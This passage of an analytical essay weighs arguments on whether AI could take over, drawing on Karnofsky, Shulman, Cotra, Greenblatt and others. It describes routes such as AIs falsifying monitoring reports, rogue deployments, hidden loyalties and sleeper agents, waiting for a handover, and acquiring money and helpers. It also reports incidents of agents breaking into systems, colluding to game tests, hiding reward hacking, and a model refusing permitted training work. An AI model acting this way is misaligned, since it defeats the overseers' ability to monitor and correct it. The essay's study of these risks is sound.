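The sharpest disagreement with Steckler is about incentives. A writer in Small Wars Journal argues that in a war between armies with human-level AI, the side that slows down to let people intervene will have its forces shattered. The writer also insists that people must still decide whether to start a war. An army could follow that rule and still leave the rest of the war to machines.

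For now, military spending and habits work against a handover. Paul Scharre, who writes about autonomous weapons, said in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez that AI takes up roughly 1 percent of the US defence budget. He sees the contest with China as one over whose military organisation can absorb the technology. But he also thinks that networked swarms of drones will probably change warfare over the next several decades, and that a complete ban on autonomous weapons is unrealistic. If he is right, Steckler's obstacles will delay a handover but not prevent it.

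### Multiplying the steps

Steckler concedes that a superintelligence might overcome any one of his obstacles, but argues that it would have to overcome all of them, and that this "compounding unlikelihood" makes the worst outcomes improbable by default. He gives no figures. As with RAND's four requirements, multiplying the separate probabilities works only if the steps are independent. A cause shared by several steps could change the answer considerably.

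Suppose that a takeover by one route needs five steps, each with a 50 percent chance. An army automates enough of its force, an AI gains control of it, nobody notices in time, the captured force is strong enough to win, and nobody retakes it. If the steps are independent, the chance of all five is

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 0.03, or 3 percent.

Now suppose that the steps share a cause. There is an even chance that someone builds a very capable AI. If they do, each step has a 90 percent chance of happening, and if they don't, each has a 10 percent chance. Taken alone, every step still has a 50 percent chance, since 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. But the chance of all five is now

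0.5 × 0.9⁵ + 0.5 × 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.30, or 30 percent.

That is more than nine times the first answer. A reader's comment on *The bullseye framework: My case against AI doom* gives a reason to expect such a shared cause. Companies will want AI that can plan, manage people, write secure software and run large organisations, and the same abilities would help at nearly every stage of a takeover. The link is weaker for steps that depend on budgets and procurement, which Steckler emphasises most, though generals would also have more reason to buy a more capable AI.

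Dependence between the steps can also support Steckler's argument. If every success alarms the defenders, each later step gets harder. If the chances of success at five successive steps are 50, 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent, the chance of completing all five is about 0.1 percent. The fierce reaction to the incidents of 2026 suggests that this effect is real, at least when people find out about them.

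The estimate also depends on how someone divides the steps. Splitting each step in two and again giving every piece a 50 percent chance would lower the estimate from 3 percent to 0.1 percent, although the facts would be the same. Steckler's three routes are alternatives, so their chances nearly add up. If the routes were independent and each had a 3 percent chance, the chance that at least one succeeds would be about 9 percent.

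Several sceptics distrust such figures altogether. *At a glance*, Narayanan and Kapoor's list of their main essays, includes one from 2024 arguing that estimates of the probability of human extinction from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. An international-relations scholar writes in *We’re all going to die?* that these percentages express personal confidence and create an "illusion of precision". Steckler's "improbable" is also a personal judgement and calls for the same caution. His conclusion holds if the steps would stay hard even with a very capable AI in the world, which his opponents deny.

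### Sceptics who still expect disasters

People who doubt that AI will take over can still think it is dangerous before anyone connects it to weapons. The Breakthrough Journal writers see little evidence that AI agents act of their own volition. They also say that every high-profile incident came from models under test, which is too strong, because Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) also covers the company's everyday use of its own model. But the writers add that software need not be autonomous "to do terrible damage", and they worry most about governments, criminals and other groups using AI as a tool. They also reject extinction as the standard for judging AI safety.

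Steckler similarly describes poorly controlled AI, especially in armed forces, as a large-scale threat that already exists and falls well short of a takeover. He wants safety advocates to concentrate on that threat. He expects officials to dismiss stories about robot armies, and thinks many measures that would make military AI safer now would also make a takeover harder.

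## The case that a capable AI could take power without being given it

Steckler, like Narayanan and Kapoor, asks what institutions will let an AI control. Other writers think an AI could gain power without the institutions' permission, if it could do what skilled people do over the internet. They disagree about how much smarter than people it would have to be.

### Winning by numbers

Holden Karnofsky argues that AIs wouldn't have to be cleverer than humans to take power. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022), he supposes that all advanced AIs want to overthrow humanity and work together, and that each can do whatever a person can do working remotely from a computer. He then asks whether they would win. He compares them to a huge and fast-growing population of skilled people on another planet, trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet. He thinks we should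 worry about such people even though they would have no bodies here.

The argument needs a great many AIs. Karnofsky estimated how many there could be from a report by Ajeya Cotra, who had compared the computing that advanced AI might need with what brains do. Training an AI takes far more computing than running it, so a company that had just trained one could run many copies. He assumed that human-level AI would arrive around 2036, that training it would take 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, and that one copy working at human speed would need 10¹⁴ operations per second. Then

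10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds ≈ 300 million years.

The computing used for training could therefore run about 300 million copies for a year. That is more than a hundred times the size of the US armed forces, including reserves, and about 6 percent of the world's working-age population. Karnofsky expected the number to grow, because the copies could earn money to rent more computers. A reader asked how a company that had spent its whole budget on training would pay to run them. He replied that investors who had backed a speculative project would invest at least that much again once it worked.

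His training figure was a guess about the 2030s. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing, projected in *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) that about ten models would exceed 10²⁶ operations by 2026. By Karnofsky's method, 10²⁶ operations would run only about 32,000 copies for a year. But a company has much more computing than one training run uses. In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, Epoch estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. According to Epoch's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), an H100 performs about 1.98 × 10¹⁵ low-precision operations per second. At Karnofsky's running cost, all of OpenAI's chips together could run

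1,700,000 × 1.98 × 10¹⁵ ÷ 10¹⁴ ≈ 34 million copies.

The computing power needed to run one copy is just as uncertain. Karnofsky's figure, 10¹⁴, is a tenth of the central estimate in Cotra's report. *Thoughts on hardware compute requirements for AGI* argues that 10¹⁴ is, if anything, too high, though a commenter there objects that chips and brains run neural circuits in fundamentally different ways. The table shows how many copies each stock of computing could run under both estimates.

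| Computing available | At 10¹⁴ operations per second | At 10¹⁵ operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky's training run of 10³⁰ operations | 300 million for a year | 30 million for a year |
| A training run of 10²⁶ operations | 32,000 for a year | 3,200 for a year |
| All of OpenAI's chips at the end of 2025 | 34 million at once | 3.4 million at once |

Running Karnofsky's 300 million copies would take about 16 million H100s. Epoch put OpenAI's share of the world's AI computing at 10 to 15 percent, which implies a world total of 11 to 17 million, so no single company could have come near his figure in 2025. *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (Denain, Ho and Sevilla, 2025) reached tens of millions by a different method, but only for the narrow set of tasks that AI could then do. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that by the end of 2027 a leading company could run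 a million superintelligent copies at 50 times human speed on 6 percent of its computing.

Even the smallest numbers in the table could matter. According to *Counting AGIs*, thousands to tens of thousands of human researchers have driven recent progress in AI, so a few thousand human-level copies could noticeably speed it up. However, rebellious copies would not get all of a company's chips, because the company needs them for its customers and its research and would notice if either stopped.

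### What if people run only a few AIs?

Karnofsky accepts that people could switch off the servers, so the AIs would need property that was safe from shutdown, which he calls an "AI headquarters". They might get people to rent it for them by paying, deceiving or threatening them. The AIs might also stay where they were and falsely report to the company that its servers were doing its work.

He expects people to install AI throughout the economy, perhaps even in robots and weapons, and thinks this would make a takeover easier. But he doesn't think a takeover depends on it, and says restraint in deploying AI might be more dangerous in many ways. If people ran only a few human-level AIs, most of the world's computers would be free for one that escaped. He describes this with Carl Shulman's phrase, "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks".

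This is a good argument against relying on a small number of AIs, but it doesn't show that keeping AI out of weapons and ministries is useless. A country could keep its computers busy running millions of AIs on research and paperwork without giving them access to its missiles.

Karnofsky's assumption that the AIs would cooperate is also doubtful. He argues that rival AIs would not keep each other in check because what matters is the total resources of AIs compared with those of humans. That argument works only if the AIs are on the same side. When a reader pointed out that even a small difference in aims might break up an alliance, Karnofsky replied that AIs developed in very similar ways might well have more in common with each other than with people, which he called reasonably likely but did not claim to have shown.

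### An opponent cleverer than anyone

Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a more capable AI and are more confident that it would win. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) explains their distinction between "hard calls" and "easy calls". Nobody can predict which moves Stockfish, a strong chess program, will make against a human champion, but anybody can predict that it will win. They likewise think it is impossible to predict how a superintelligence would defeat humanity but easy to predict that it would.

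They also think that an AI at the level of a "moderately genius human" would be enough, because it could copy itself almost instantly, while a human takes about twenty years to grow up, and the copies could work day and night towards the same goal. *The Problem* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded and Soares leads, gives a minimum for what a superintelligence could do. It describes a small nation of brilliant scientists who think ten thousand times as fast as ordinary people, and so do almost 200 years of thinking each week. MIRI concedes that experiments would slow them down, but expects them to plan so carefully that they would need few.

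The chess comparison leaves out that Stockfish starts each game with as many pieces as its opponent, whereas an AI that nobody has connected to anything starts with very few resources. Stockfish would lose to an ordinary club player if it had only a king and two pawns. People who want to withhold access are trying to keep the AI in a similar position, so Yudkowsky and Soares need to show that it could acquire resources anyway.

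The Spectator reports that, according to the book, a new superintelligence would probably need humans to let it work at first. The magazine adds that an AI that had to trick or bribe us would still be vulnerable, because we could shut it down.

### Money, computers, helpers and a decisive advantage

Carl Shulman, a longtime researcher and writer on advanced AI, goes through the steps in more detail in Dwarkesh Patel's 2023 interview *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*. Patel raised the chess argument that nobody can describe the winning moves of a much stronger player. Shulman answered that if an outcome is likely, it shouldn't be very hard to sketch some plausible ways of reaching it. One can explain how good players build up a position without knowing their next move.

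He thinks the decisive loss of control could come early and go unnoticed. Developers train, test and monitor an AI with software, and an AI good enough at hacking could tamper with that software so that they kept getting reassuring reports about a system they no longer controlled. Keeping the AI away from military systems would not prevent this, because it would be using the access it already has by running on somebody's computers.

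The AI would next need money. Shulman points out that North Korea's government already steals cryptocurrency for revenue. Yudkowsky and Soares describe an AI model with an account on X that asked for funds to hire a server and now holds more than $50 million in cryptocurrency donated by its audience. The donors gave openly to an account they found interesting, so the case shows that an AI can raise money but not that it could hide a fortune. Patel objected that the financial system is full of delays and that opening a bank account requires a person. Shulman granted that tens of billions of stolen dollars would not be enough to build a national army, but he saw the money mainly as a way to hire people.

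An AI with money could rent computers through its helpers or by posing as an ordinary customer. This may be the easiest step, because renting a server doesn't require anyone to turn up in person, and most of the world's AI chips probably don't belong to the leading AI developers.

The helpers need not know whom they are working for. Shulman also imagines an AI offering its technology to governments that have fallen behind, in return for land and workers. When Patel doubted that any government would be stupid enough to accept, Shulman replied that each might fear another would accept first. He compares the AI to the Spanish conquerors of Mexico, who were few but did most of their fighting through allies they gathered among the Aztecs' enemies. Those allies later lost their own freedom. The Spaniards, however, arrived with weapons they could use, while an AI would have only advice and technology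 to offer until somebody built something for it.

Patel added that people manage long deceptions too. For decades Lyndon Johnson persuaded southern conservatives that he was their best hope of keeping the old order in the South, and then, as president, he worked to end it. But Johnson was a senator from Texas whom his backers met in person, and they had some reason to think he was one of them.

To complete its takeover, the AI would need an advantage that armies could not overcome. Several of these writers suppose that it could invent weapons of mass destruction and threaten to use them to deter any response. Shulman thinks better targeting and intelligence could also make a small ally too strong to attack. Patel pointed out that the Taliban and the Vietcong had beaten a far better-armed United States. Shulman answered that the Americans could destroy any fixed position but held back for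 moral and political reasons, and that an AI without such scruples could watch everyone through their phones. This surveillance would help the AI keep power, but it would first have to win a war.

Shulman thinks an AI might well prefer to wait. If people didn't know their systems had turned against them, they would go on building automated factories and armies for the AI. The takeover might then consist of machines ignoring a general's order. In his view, the AI's reasons to move early are the risk of discovery and the chance that a newer AI would replace it. The easiest route to power he describes thus depends on governments handing over their armies, though the AI would already have secretly taken control of the software.

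In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (2025), a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book for the law and national security website Lawfare, the journalist Jakub Kraus objects that "intelligence is not the same as power". The book tells the story of a fictional AI called Sable that gets past one obstacle after another, and Kraus points to places where it might be stopped. Better security at its developer might prevent Sable from stealing a copy of itself, and cheap AI monitors might catch it plotting. He adds that by the time a superintelligence existed, there might be billions of other capable AIs in its way. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that we wouldn't know how to keep those AIs on our side. Kraus thinks we might need only enough control over them to prevent widespread collusion.

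Kraus also finds it implausible that the world would fail to notice Sable's rise. In the book, Sable can prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical problem, yet its makers do no real safety testing. By October 2026, real developers were testing their models and publicly reporting alarming results. This favours Kraus's account of how much warning there would be, though warning doesn't ensure an adequate response.

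### Why take what people will give you?

MIRI's *Takeover Not Required* (2025), an essay that represents its author's views and not those of the whole institute, predicts that an AI will gain power without a struggle because people will hand over control "willingly and enthusiastically" and then miss the chance to take it back. The essay challenges the assumption that institutions will keep withholding access. It explicitly leaves aside how an AI might escape and set up its own base, so it doesn't support the claim that an AI could take access by itself.

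It imagines two investment firms with equally good trading AIs. One has a team that studies every recommendation before acting on it, and the other simply does what its AI recommends. If the AI trades better than people, the second firm can make hundreds or thousands more trades a day and will earn much more. The example assumes that the AI is reliable, which is what the careful firm is checking. Still, once an AI had a long record of success, the checking would start to look like a waste of money.

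Taking the access back would be harder still. Suppose a hospital saves 100 lives a week, adopts an AI and then saves 200. Removing the AI would now mean 100 more deaths a week, even though nobody blamed the hospital for those deaths before. The essay gives the example of Thomas Edison's death in 1931, when the US government considered honouring him by cutting off the nation's electricity for two minutes. Critics said this would cost tens of millions of dollars and put lives at risk, so President Hoover settled for a voluntary one-minute dimming of lights.

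Narayanan and Kapoor's example of self-driving cars doesn't fully answer this, because when Cruise lost its licence, its passengers could take an ordinary taxi. Switching off a system that runs a country's hospitals or electricity would be much more like switching off the electricity in 1931.

### How easy a takeover has to be

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who has written at length about power-seeking AI, thinks the classic arguments assume, not always explicitly, that an AI could take over very easily, with near-certain success, and in many different ways. He thinks this would be extremely frightening if true. If it were only partly true, an AI that wanted more power might still have good reason not to try to take over.

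Suppose that an AI chooses as though weighing up the odds. Let T be how good a successful takeover would be by its standards, F how good a failed attempt would be, and B how good the best peaceful alternative would be. If an attempt succeeds with probability p, it is worth making when

pT + (1 − p)F > B, which means p > (B − F) ÷ (T − F).

If success is certain, the AI should try whenever a takeover is even slightly better than the alternative. Carlsmith uses an old example from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, an AI whose only aim is to make one paperclip. It takes over the world to make sure that the paperclip exists. If the AI valued that certainty at 100, not trying and probably having its paperclip anyway at 99, and a failed attempt that got it shut down and its paperclip destroyed at 0, it would need more than a 99 percent chance of success, which most takeover plans don't have.

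An ambitious AI would attempt a takeover at much worse odds than a less ambitious one. If it valued the peaceful alternative only a tenth as much as a successful takeover, and a failed attempt at nothing, any chance of success above 10 percent would be enough. So the difficulty of a takeover doesn't protect us from every misaligned AI, but it makes what the AI wants matter much more and gives us reason to offer AIs a peaceful alternative they would value.

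Carlsmith makes a similar point about rules that an AI has learned to follow, such as not lying. An AI with hundreds of ways to take power could probably find one that didn't break its rules, but if every workable plan required lying to people or breaking into data centres, fairly crude training against lying and hacking might be enough to stop it.

One of his readers argued that most AIs would do better to earn money lawfully, because war is wasteful and other AIs would fight back. MIRI replies in *The Problem* that trade protects the weaker side only while the stronger side gains more from trading than from overpowering it, just as people stopped "trading" with horses once they had cars. That comparison is much weaker while AIs still need human work.

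Withholding access can affect each part of this calculation. Every guarded system an AI has to break into lowers its chance of success and removes some of its routes. This could determine what a weaker AI does, though it might make no difference to one that could get past any safeguard.

### Skill and permission

An AI can get into a guarded system if the system's owners let it in or if it is skilled enough to get past them. The less skill it has, the more it needs permission. An AI that hacks about as well as an average criminal could disrupt a power company if the company had given it a login to the control room, but probably not otherwise. A more capable AI might persuade an engineer to let it in, and a superintelligence might get in without anyone's help.

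Some of the disagreement therefore comes from people imagining AIs with different levels of capability. Steckler's list of guarded and offline equipment is a good reason to doubt that an AI somewhat better than today's could take power, but Yudkowsky and Soares are mostly writing about one far more capable than that. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 are near the low end of this range. They took access that nobody had granted, but they were bad at covering their tracks.

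The two sides would disagree even if they agreed on how capable the AI was. Steckler doubts that even a superintelligence would overcome all the obstacles he describes, while Yudkowsky and Soares think that even an AI on the level of a human genius would win. Karnofsky's scenario, in which AIs are no smarter than people but vastly more numerous, is the hardest to settle because it depends on how many AIs there are and whether they cooperate.

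MIRI and Kraus also disagree about how long AI will stay near the human level. MIRI thinks a long stay is unlikely, while Kraus is not convinced that there will be a sudden jump. A reader of *The Problem* remarked that three years of near-human AI would make it much more complicated to judge whether a takeover was likely. During such a period, AIs might not yet be able to seize what they needed, and the access that people chose to give them would matter most.

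## The case that the handover is coming and would make a takeover easier

Someone who believes an AI could take the access it wanted can still expect people to hand over much of it first. On this view, a takeover doesn't strictly require integrating AI into military and government systems, but integration lowers the capability an AI would need, and governments and armies are likely to go ahead with it.

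A short calculation shows how much restraint could achieve. If C now stands for an AI takeover and I for integration,

P(C) = P(I) × P(C | I) + P(not I) × P(C | not I).

Suppose, for illustration, that integration has an 80 percent chance of happening, and that a takeover has a 10 percent chance if it does and a 2 percent chance if it doesn't. The total chance of a takeover is then 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.084, or 8.4 percent. If governments halved the chance of integration, the total would fall to 0.4 × 0.10 + 0.6 × 0.02 = 0.052, or 5.2 percent. That would be well worth doing, but even preventing integration entirely would leave a 2 percent risk. People who warn of a handover mostly argue that a figure like 80 percent is realistic and that integration would make a takeover much more likely.

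### How defence turns into dependence

Ajeya Cotra explains in Planned Obsolescence how self-protection could lead to a handover. Just as police need cars to catch criminals who drive, she thinks people will increasingly need AI to protect themselves from AI. This has already begun in software, where AI systems can find so many flaws in important programs that developers have to use AI to find and repair them in time. Cotra expects other defenders to follow if the threats they face grow in the same way. Auditors may need AI to catch fraud that is subtler and far more frequent, and readers may need it to filter out propaganda that could persuade them of nearly anything. If intelligent drones can hunt down anyone anywhere, the police may need drones and AI surveillance to keep assassination under control.

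Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to keep important work from AI until it has proved reliable. Cotra argues that defenders can't wait that long, because attackers will use AI before then. But defenders can use AI without giving it authority. A developer can use it to find a flaw and still have a person approve the repair, and an auditor can treat what it flags as advice. Cotra's argument is strongest where an attack comes too fast for anyone to approve the response, as a drone swarm attack might.

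Militaries are her most important case. She expects every country's military eventually to depend wholly on AI to defend against other countries' AI-run militaries. Developers will probably train all these systems in broadly similar ways, and that training could easily give the systems reasons to undermine human control. If the AIs running the American and Chinese forces were both severely misaligned, they might cooperate to disempower both governments even if they wanted different things, because each might prefer sharing power with the other to staying under human orders.

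Cotra thinks the situation would be precarious even if every AI did what its makers wanted. The leading companies are only a few months apart, which keeps any one of them from becoming indispensable. If AI came to do most AI research, progress could speed up so much that a few months' lead became an enormous gap in capability. Other companies' systems might then be no match for the leader's. If the leader were Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, we might have to "rely entirely on Claude to protect ourselves from Claude".

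A company in that position might supply the police and the army with AI loyal to its chief executive, which Cotra compares to having foreign double agents run the government. It might instead keep its best AI to itself and use it to develop weapons that threatened the American military. The second route would not require the government to connect AI to anything, but it depends on a very fast jump in capability. If progress were more gradual, rivals would have time to catch up and the government to step in.

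### An AI that waits

AI 2027, a scenario that the nonprofit AI Futures Project published in 2025, includes a secret alliance between American and Chinese AIs of the kind Cotra describes. Scott Alexander, one of its co-authors, explains the reasoning behind it in Astral Codex Ten's *How Could AI Kill All Humans?*. An AI that released a bioweapon today would still need human maintainers, the problem RAND identified. It might avoid this by inventing self-replicating machines, but those may be physically impossible, so the simplest course is to wait.

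In Alexander's version, the AI behaves much as today's models do. Researchers find worrying signs, but the company fears losing to China, so it spends six more weeks on safety and then releases the AI. The AI takes most people's jobs and advises those who still have one. Armies replace soldiers with drones, and factories replace workers with robots that can build more robots. Once robots outnumber people, the AI can kill everyone by any method, because the mines, lorries and factories that supply its data centres no longer need human workers. According to CNA's *How would AI kill all humans?*, a superintelligent AI uses a bioweapon in one of AI 2027's endings.

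Waiting would make RAND's four requirements much easier for an AI to meet. People would give it control of the machinery and build the robots that let it survive without them. It would still need the aim and would have to conceal it for years, but it wouldn't have to hide a weapons programme, because people would be building the weapons openly for their own reasons.

Alexander's scenario relies on people building robots very quickly. In CNA's article, a professor in Sydney argues that planning rules, courts and protesters would obstruct an AI that wanted to cover the planet in factories, and points out that people are already resisting data centres. These obstacles would also slow the building of Alexander's robots. But he invites sceptics to choose a later decade, so in his scenario slower construction would give people more time and still lead to the same outcome.

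Leopold Aschenbrenner made a similar argument about competitive pressure in 2024, forecasting that AI would be in critical military systems within a few years because an army that refused it would lose to one that used it. An essay in War Room (2024), the US Army War College's online journal, argued that moral objections should not limit the development of "empowered" military AI, because such objections had rarely stopped people from developing horrible weapons.

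His forecast has held up fairly well on policy. Singh's *A Pentagon Memo Called It an "Arms Race." That Was the Point* describes a memorandum of 9 January 2026 in which the US Secretary of Defense ordered the military to become an "AI-first" fighting force. Singh objects that the Pentagon took the arms race for granted, and that outsiders can't measure who is ahead because the figures come from companies that profit from the race. If she is right, the pressure to hand over authority rests partly on claims that nobody has checked. That makes the pressure easier to question, but generals who believe they are losing will act on that belief even if it is wrong.

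### Weapons, procurement and secrecy

In August 2026, Khursheed and Turner applied these worries to weapons in *Misaligned AIs could use killer robots to take over*, a post on the forum LessWrong. They argue that military procurement is already handing weapons over to AI and that secrecy hides the warning signs. Steckler, who rejects the conclusion, cites the post as a summary of the field.

Recent contracts give the claim about procurement some support. According to Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons*, the Pentagon launched a $100 million prize in 2026 for drone swarms that people could direct by voice, and SpaceX and Anthropic reportedly both made pitches. But in March 2026 no weapon in use was fully autonomous, and people were still involved at some point in every attack. OpenAI agreed to supply the Pentagon on condition that its technology would not direct autonomous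 weapons. It planned to enforce this by keeping its models in data centres, reasoning that a weapon making its own decisions in battle needs the model on board. Transformer considers these limits thin, because a model in a data centre could still help plan attacks for weapons that stayed in contact with it.

An army can also buy thousands of weapons that steer themselves without giving any single AI control over them. A takeover by robots needs one AI system, or several that cooperate, to command a large part of the force. Purchases of separate drones running simple software are weak evidence that AI is gaining that kind of command. Contracts for a common system that directs many kinds of weapons would be much stronger evidence.

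The secrecy claim has independent support. In Just Security's *The Double Black Box*, the legal scholar Ashley Deeks points out that even programmers often can't tell why an AI system reached its recommendation, and that national security work is closed to most outsiders. When governments use AI in that work, Congress, the courts and inspectors general find it harder to check the executive, and officials don't fully understand their own decisions.

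Ordinary companies already struggle to notice problems in their own systems. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in August 2026, Dwarkesh Patel recounted how OpenAI's agents had secretly left messages to help each other do well on tests, and how staff took more than a month to catch them. The company later described the episode at a security conference. If it had happened on a classified network, the public might never have heard about it, and other developers could not have learned from it. But classified systems are often cut off from the internet, which would make it harder for an AI inside one to spread.

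### A takeover that starts inside an AI company

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, expects the first dangerous handover to happen inside an AI company. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him for 80,000 Hours in 2025, suggested that these companies might automate themselves first because they understand their own work best, pay some of the highest salaries in the world, and believe that automating their research would set off a self-reinforcing loop of progress. Greenblatt agreed that people close to AI already benefit from it most, and expected the gap to widen. He put the chance that AI would be able to largely automate such a company at about 25 percent within four years and 50 percent within eight. Computing power would then be so valuable for research that customers might get hardly any of it. An AI company could therefore run almost entirely on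 AI while most ministries still used it for paperwork.

Staff at an AI company could not read everything that their AI workers produced, and might not understand it if they did. Misaligned AIs could exploit this by running what Greenblatt calls a "rogue deployment", using the company's computers for work that nobody monitors. They could then tamper with the training of the next generation so that it served them instead of the company. A government that refused to connect AI to its missiles would have no influence over this unless it also regulated the company.

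Greenblatt then describes several ways AIs could go from controlling the company to taking over the world. Very superhuman AIs might invent weapons that no army could resist, or manipulate people into acting wildly against their own interests. Less capable ones might escape, build up an independent industrial base and release a bioweapon. In the story he finds most plausible, "humans give the AIs everything they need". The AIs cure diseases, build up industry and falsify the experiments that would reveal their aims. They act openly only if people get in the way, which may never happen.

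His "sudden robot coup" also doesn't require very superhuman abilities. The United States and China each build an enormous robot army to keep up with the other, and the robots on both sides then turn on their owners. Greenblatt thinks this could succeed even while human troops still looked stronger, because cyberattacks could disrupt their response. He acknowledges wide disagreement about how much intelligence alone helps in a takeover, and how much depends on things like the number of missiles each side has. This matters less in the two scenarios where people supply the industry or the robots, which may be why he finds the first so plausible.

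An AI that planned to wait might still act early, for the reasons Shulman gives or out of impatience. Greenblatt hopes to exploit this. If safety measures improved faster than AI did, a misaligned AI would see its chances shrinking and might make a clumsy attempt that people could catch and study. It would gain by waiting, though, if AI improved faster than the safety measures.

By August 2026, Greenblatt had worked out in more detail how the AIs might become misaligned. He told the Dwarkesh Podcast that they need not start out malicious. Training rewards them for high scores, which they sometimes get by cheating. The company punishes the cheating it catches, so only the cheating it misses gets rewarded, and each generation learns to keep its deceptions going for longer. AI research speeds up anyway, because much of the work on capabilities is easy to check. Safety work is often subtle and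 harder to check, so it falls behind.

Patel asked why punishment wouldn't teach the AIs not to cheat, as it mostly does with children. He also said that Anthropic had found less bad behaviour in its audits as it did more of the kind of training that was supposed to cause it. Greenblatt agreed that better scores were some evidence of better behaviour, but said that the models probably recognised most of the tests. He had expected bad behaviour to become rarer while the worst cases became more extreme, and thought this had roughly happened, apart from a recent rise in frequency that surprised him. His account is difficult to test in advance because a pattern of fewer but worse incidents is hard to distinguish from real improvement until something serious happens.

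Greenblatt also thinks that if the AIs that take over the research are trustworthy and careful, they could make their successors even more trustworthy. Even then, he can imagine them reporting that they can't make the next generation safe in time and need governments to slow AI development.

### Soldiers who would not refuse

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought describe a danger that doesn't depend on misalignment. They point out that even dictators need soldiers to fight, officials to administer and workers to keep the economy going, and that any of these people can refuse. AI that could do all this work would let a ruler manage without them. It could also outlast strikes and civil disobedience, and replace the people who had helped the ruler into power.

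They don't think armies would build such systems by default, because law and public scrutiny would discourage it. In one of their examples, tension with a rival power leads officials to buy robots in place of soldiers. The head of state insists that the robots obey the commander-in-chief, and the developers, in a hurry, train them to follow both the law and the head of state without deciding which takes priority. Later the head of state gives an illegal order and the robots carry it out, so the purchase could enable a coup even if nobody was planning one at the time.

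A takeover may not require replacing the whole army. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar note that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. This weakens Steckler's argument from the size of the American military, at least when the plotters are human. The point applies less to a rogue AI, because troops who would stand aside for a general they find acceptable might well fight a machine.

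The loyalty could also be secret. The head of an AI company could order its AI workforce to make the next models loyal to him, and those models could pass the loyalty on to their successors until some controlled military robots. The robots would pass their security tests and then carry out the coup. Researchers have already built demonstration models, known as sleeper agents, that hide their goals until they can act on them.

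Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar also consider a small group with sole access to AI far better than anyone else's. The group could develop weapons without employing anyone who might alert the public. Their other main dangers all depend on governments and armies using AI, so keeping AI out of those institutions would help against most routes to a coup but not this one. A human coup could also end in an AI takeover if the plotters relied on AI that was hiding its own aims and later seized power from them.

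On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Greenblatt agreed that if AIs did whatever their users wanted, governments would no longer be limited by the need to find people willing to carry out their plans. AI that refuses wicked orders could preserve that limit, but he thinks an AI with moral views of its own may also refuse to be corrected. He said that Claude often declines to help train another AI that lacks the usual restrictions, although this is a normal task for Anthropic's researchers. In a company that depended on its AI workers, such a refusal could stop people from fixing a dangerous fault.

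Greenblatt on balance prefers AI that serves its user within fixed limits. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose similar limits, requiring AI to follow the law and not help anyone insert secret loyalties into AI systems. Rules like these are easier to check than a general conscience. They would not stop a ruler who had the law changed first, and Greenblatt suspects that the most powerful users would simply override them.

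### Measuring exposure

If a handover is under way, governments need some way to tell how far it has gone. *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), also known as the Loss of Control Playbook, suggests looking at an AI's surroundings, because nobody yet understands well how its abilities and tendencies contribute to losing control. It considers the deployment context (what people use the AI for and where), the AI's affordances (the means it has of affecting the world) and its permissions. These resemble the criticality, access and permissions in the International AI Safety Report.

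They count military systems, critical infrastructure and AI research and development among high-stakes contexts. For any system, they recommend asking whether it needs each affordance, working out everything that affordance would make possible, and granting only the permissions the task requires. They also warn that a more advanced AI might persuade its users to give it more permissions. The table applies their questions to four imaginary systems.

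| System | Deployment context | Affordances | Permissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts a navy's spare-parts needs | High-stakes: military | Can read the stock records | May advise only |
| Carries out research at an AI developer | High-stakes: AI research and development | Code, training data and thousands of chips | May run experiments without separate approval |
| Balances supply on a power grid | High-stakes: critical infrastructure | Switches and power stations | May act unless an engineer intervenes |
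| Answers a shoe shop's customers | Ordinary | Order records and a refund button | May refund up to £50 |

The research system has no weapons, but it is much more exposed than the navy's forecaster, and arguably more than the grid controller, because it could influence the AIs that later run everything else. A survey limited to armies and ministries would leave it out.

Stix and colleagues give no formula for combining the three factors and no estimate of how likely any disaster is. But they tell officials to look for failures that could spread between connected systems, which matters because a hundred modest systems built on the same model might all go wrong in the same way. They think society is likely to reach the "state of vulnerability" that must come before a loss of control. If it does, they think something would very likely set off such a loss eventually, since even well-aligned systems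 sometimes malfunction.

### Can people limit or reverse their dependence?

Steckler answers that the American military changes far too slowly to suddenly become irreversibly reliant on AI. Governments can also change suppliers. Transformer reports that in early 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed his department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to give the military unrestricted access to its models. OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours. Singh quotes the January memorandum's instruction that system designs must let the Pentagon replace components quickly.

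The dispute shows that the state can still overrule a leading AI company, though Cotra fears it may one day lose that ability. But replacing one company's AI with another's leaves the military just as dependent on AI, and works only while competitors are about equally good. The Pentagon also turned against a supplier for insisting on limits, which should worry anyone who wants tighter ones.

Cotra proposes two safeguards against a company becoming too powerful. The law could require companies to sell any model they use internally, and to train their models to obey the law instead of the company, with internal controls to stop a chief executive from secretly changing that training. An outside body would have to verify both. Selling every model would prevent a company from keeping a superhuman workforce to itself, but it would also give criminals better tools, which would make everyone else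 more dependent on AI for protection. Cotra also considers keeping several companies at the same level, but finds that this conflicts with safety too, because a close race leaves less time to make AI trustworthy.

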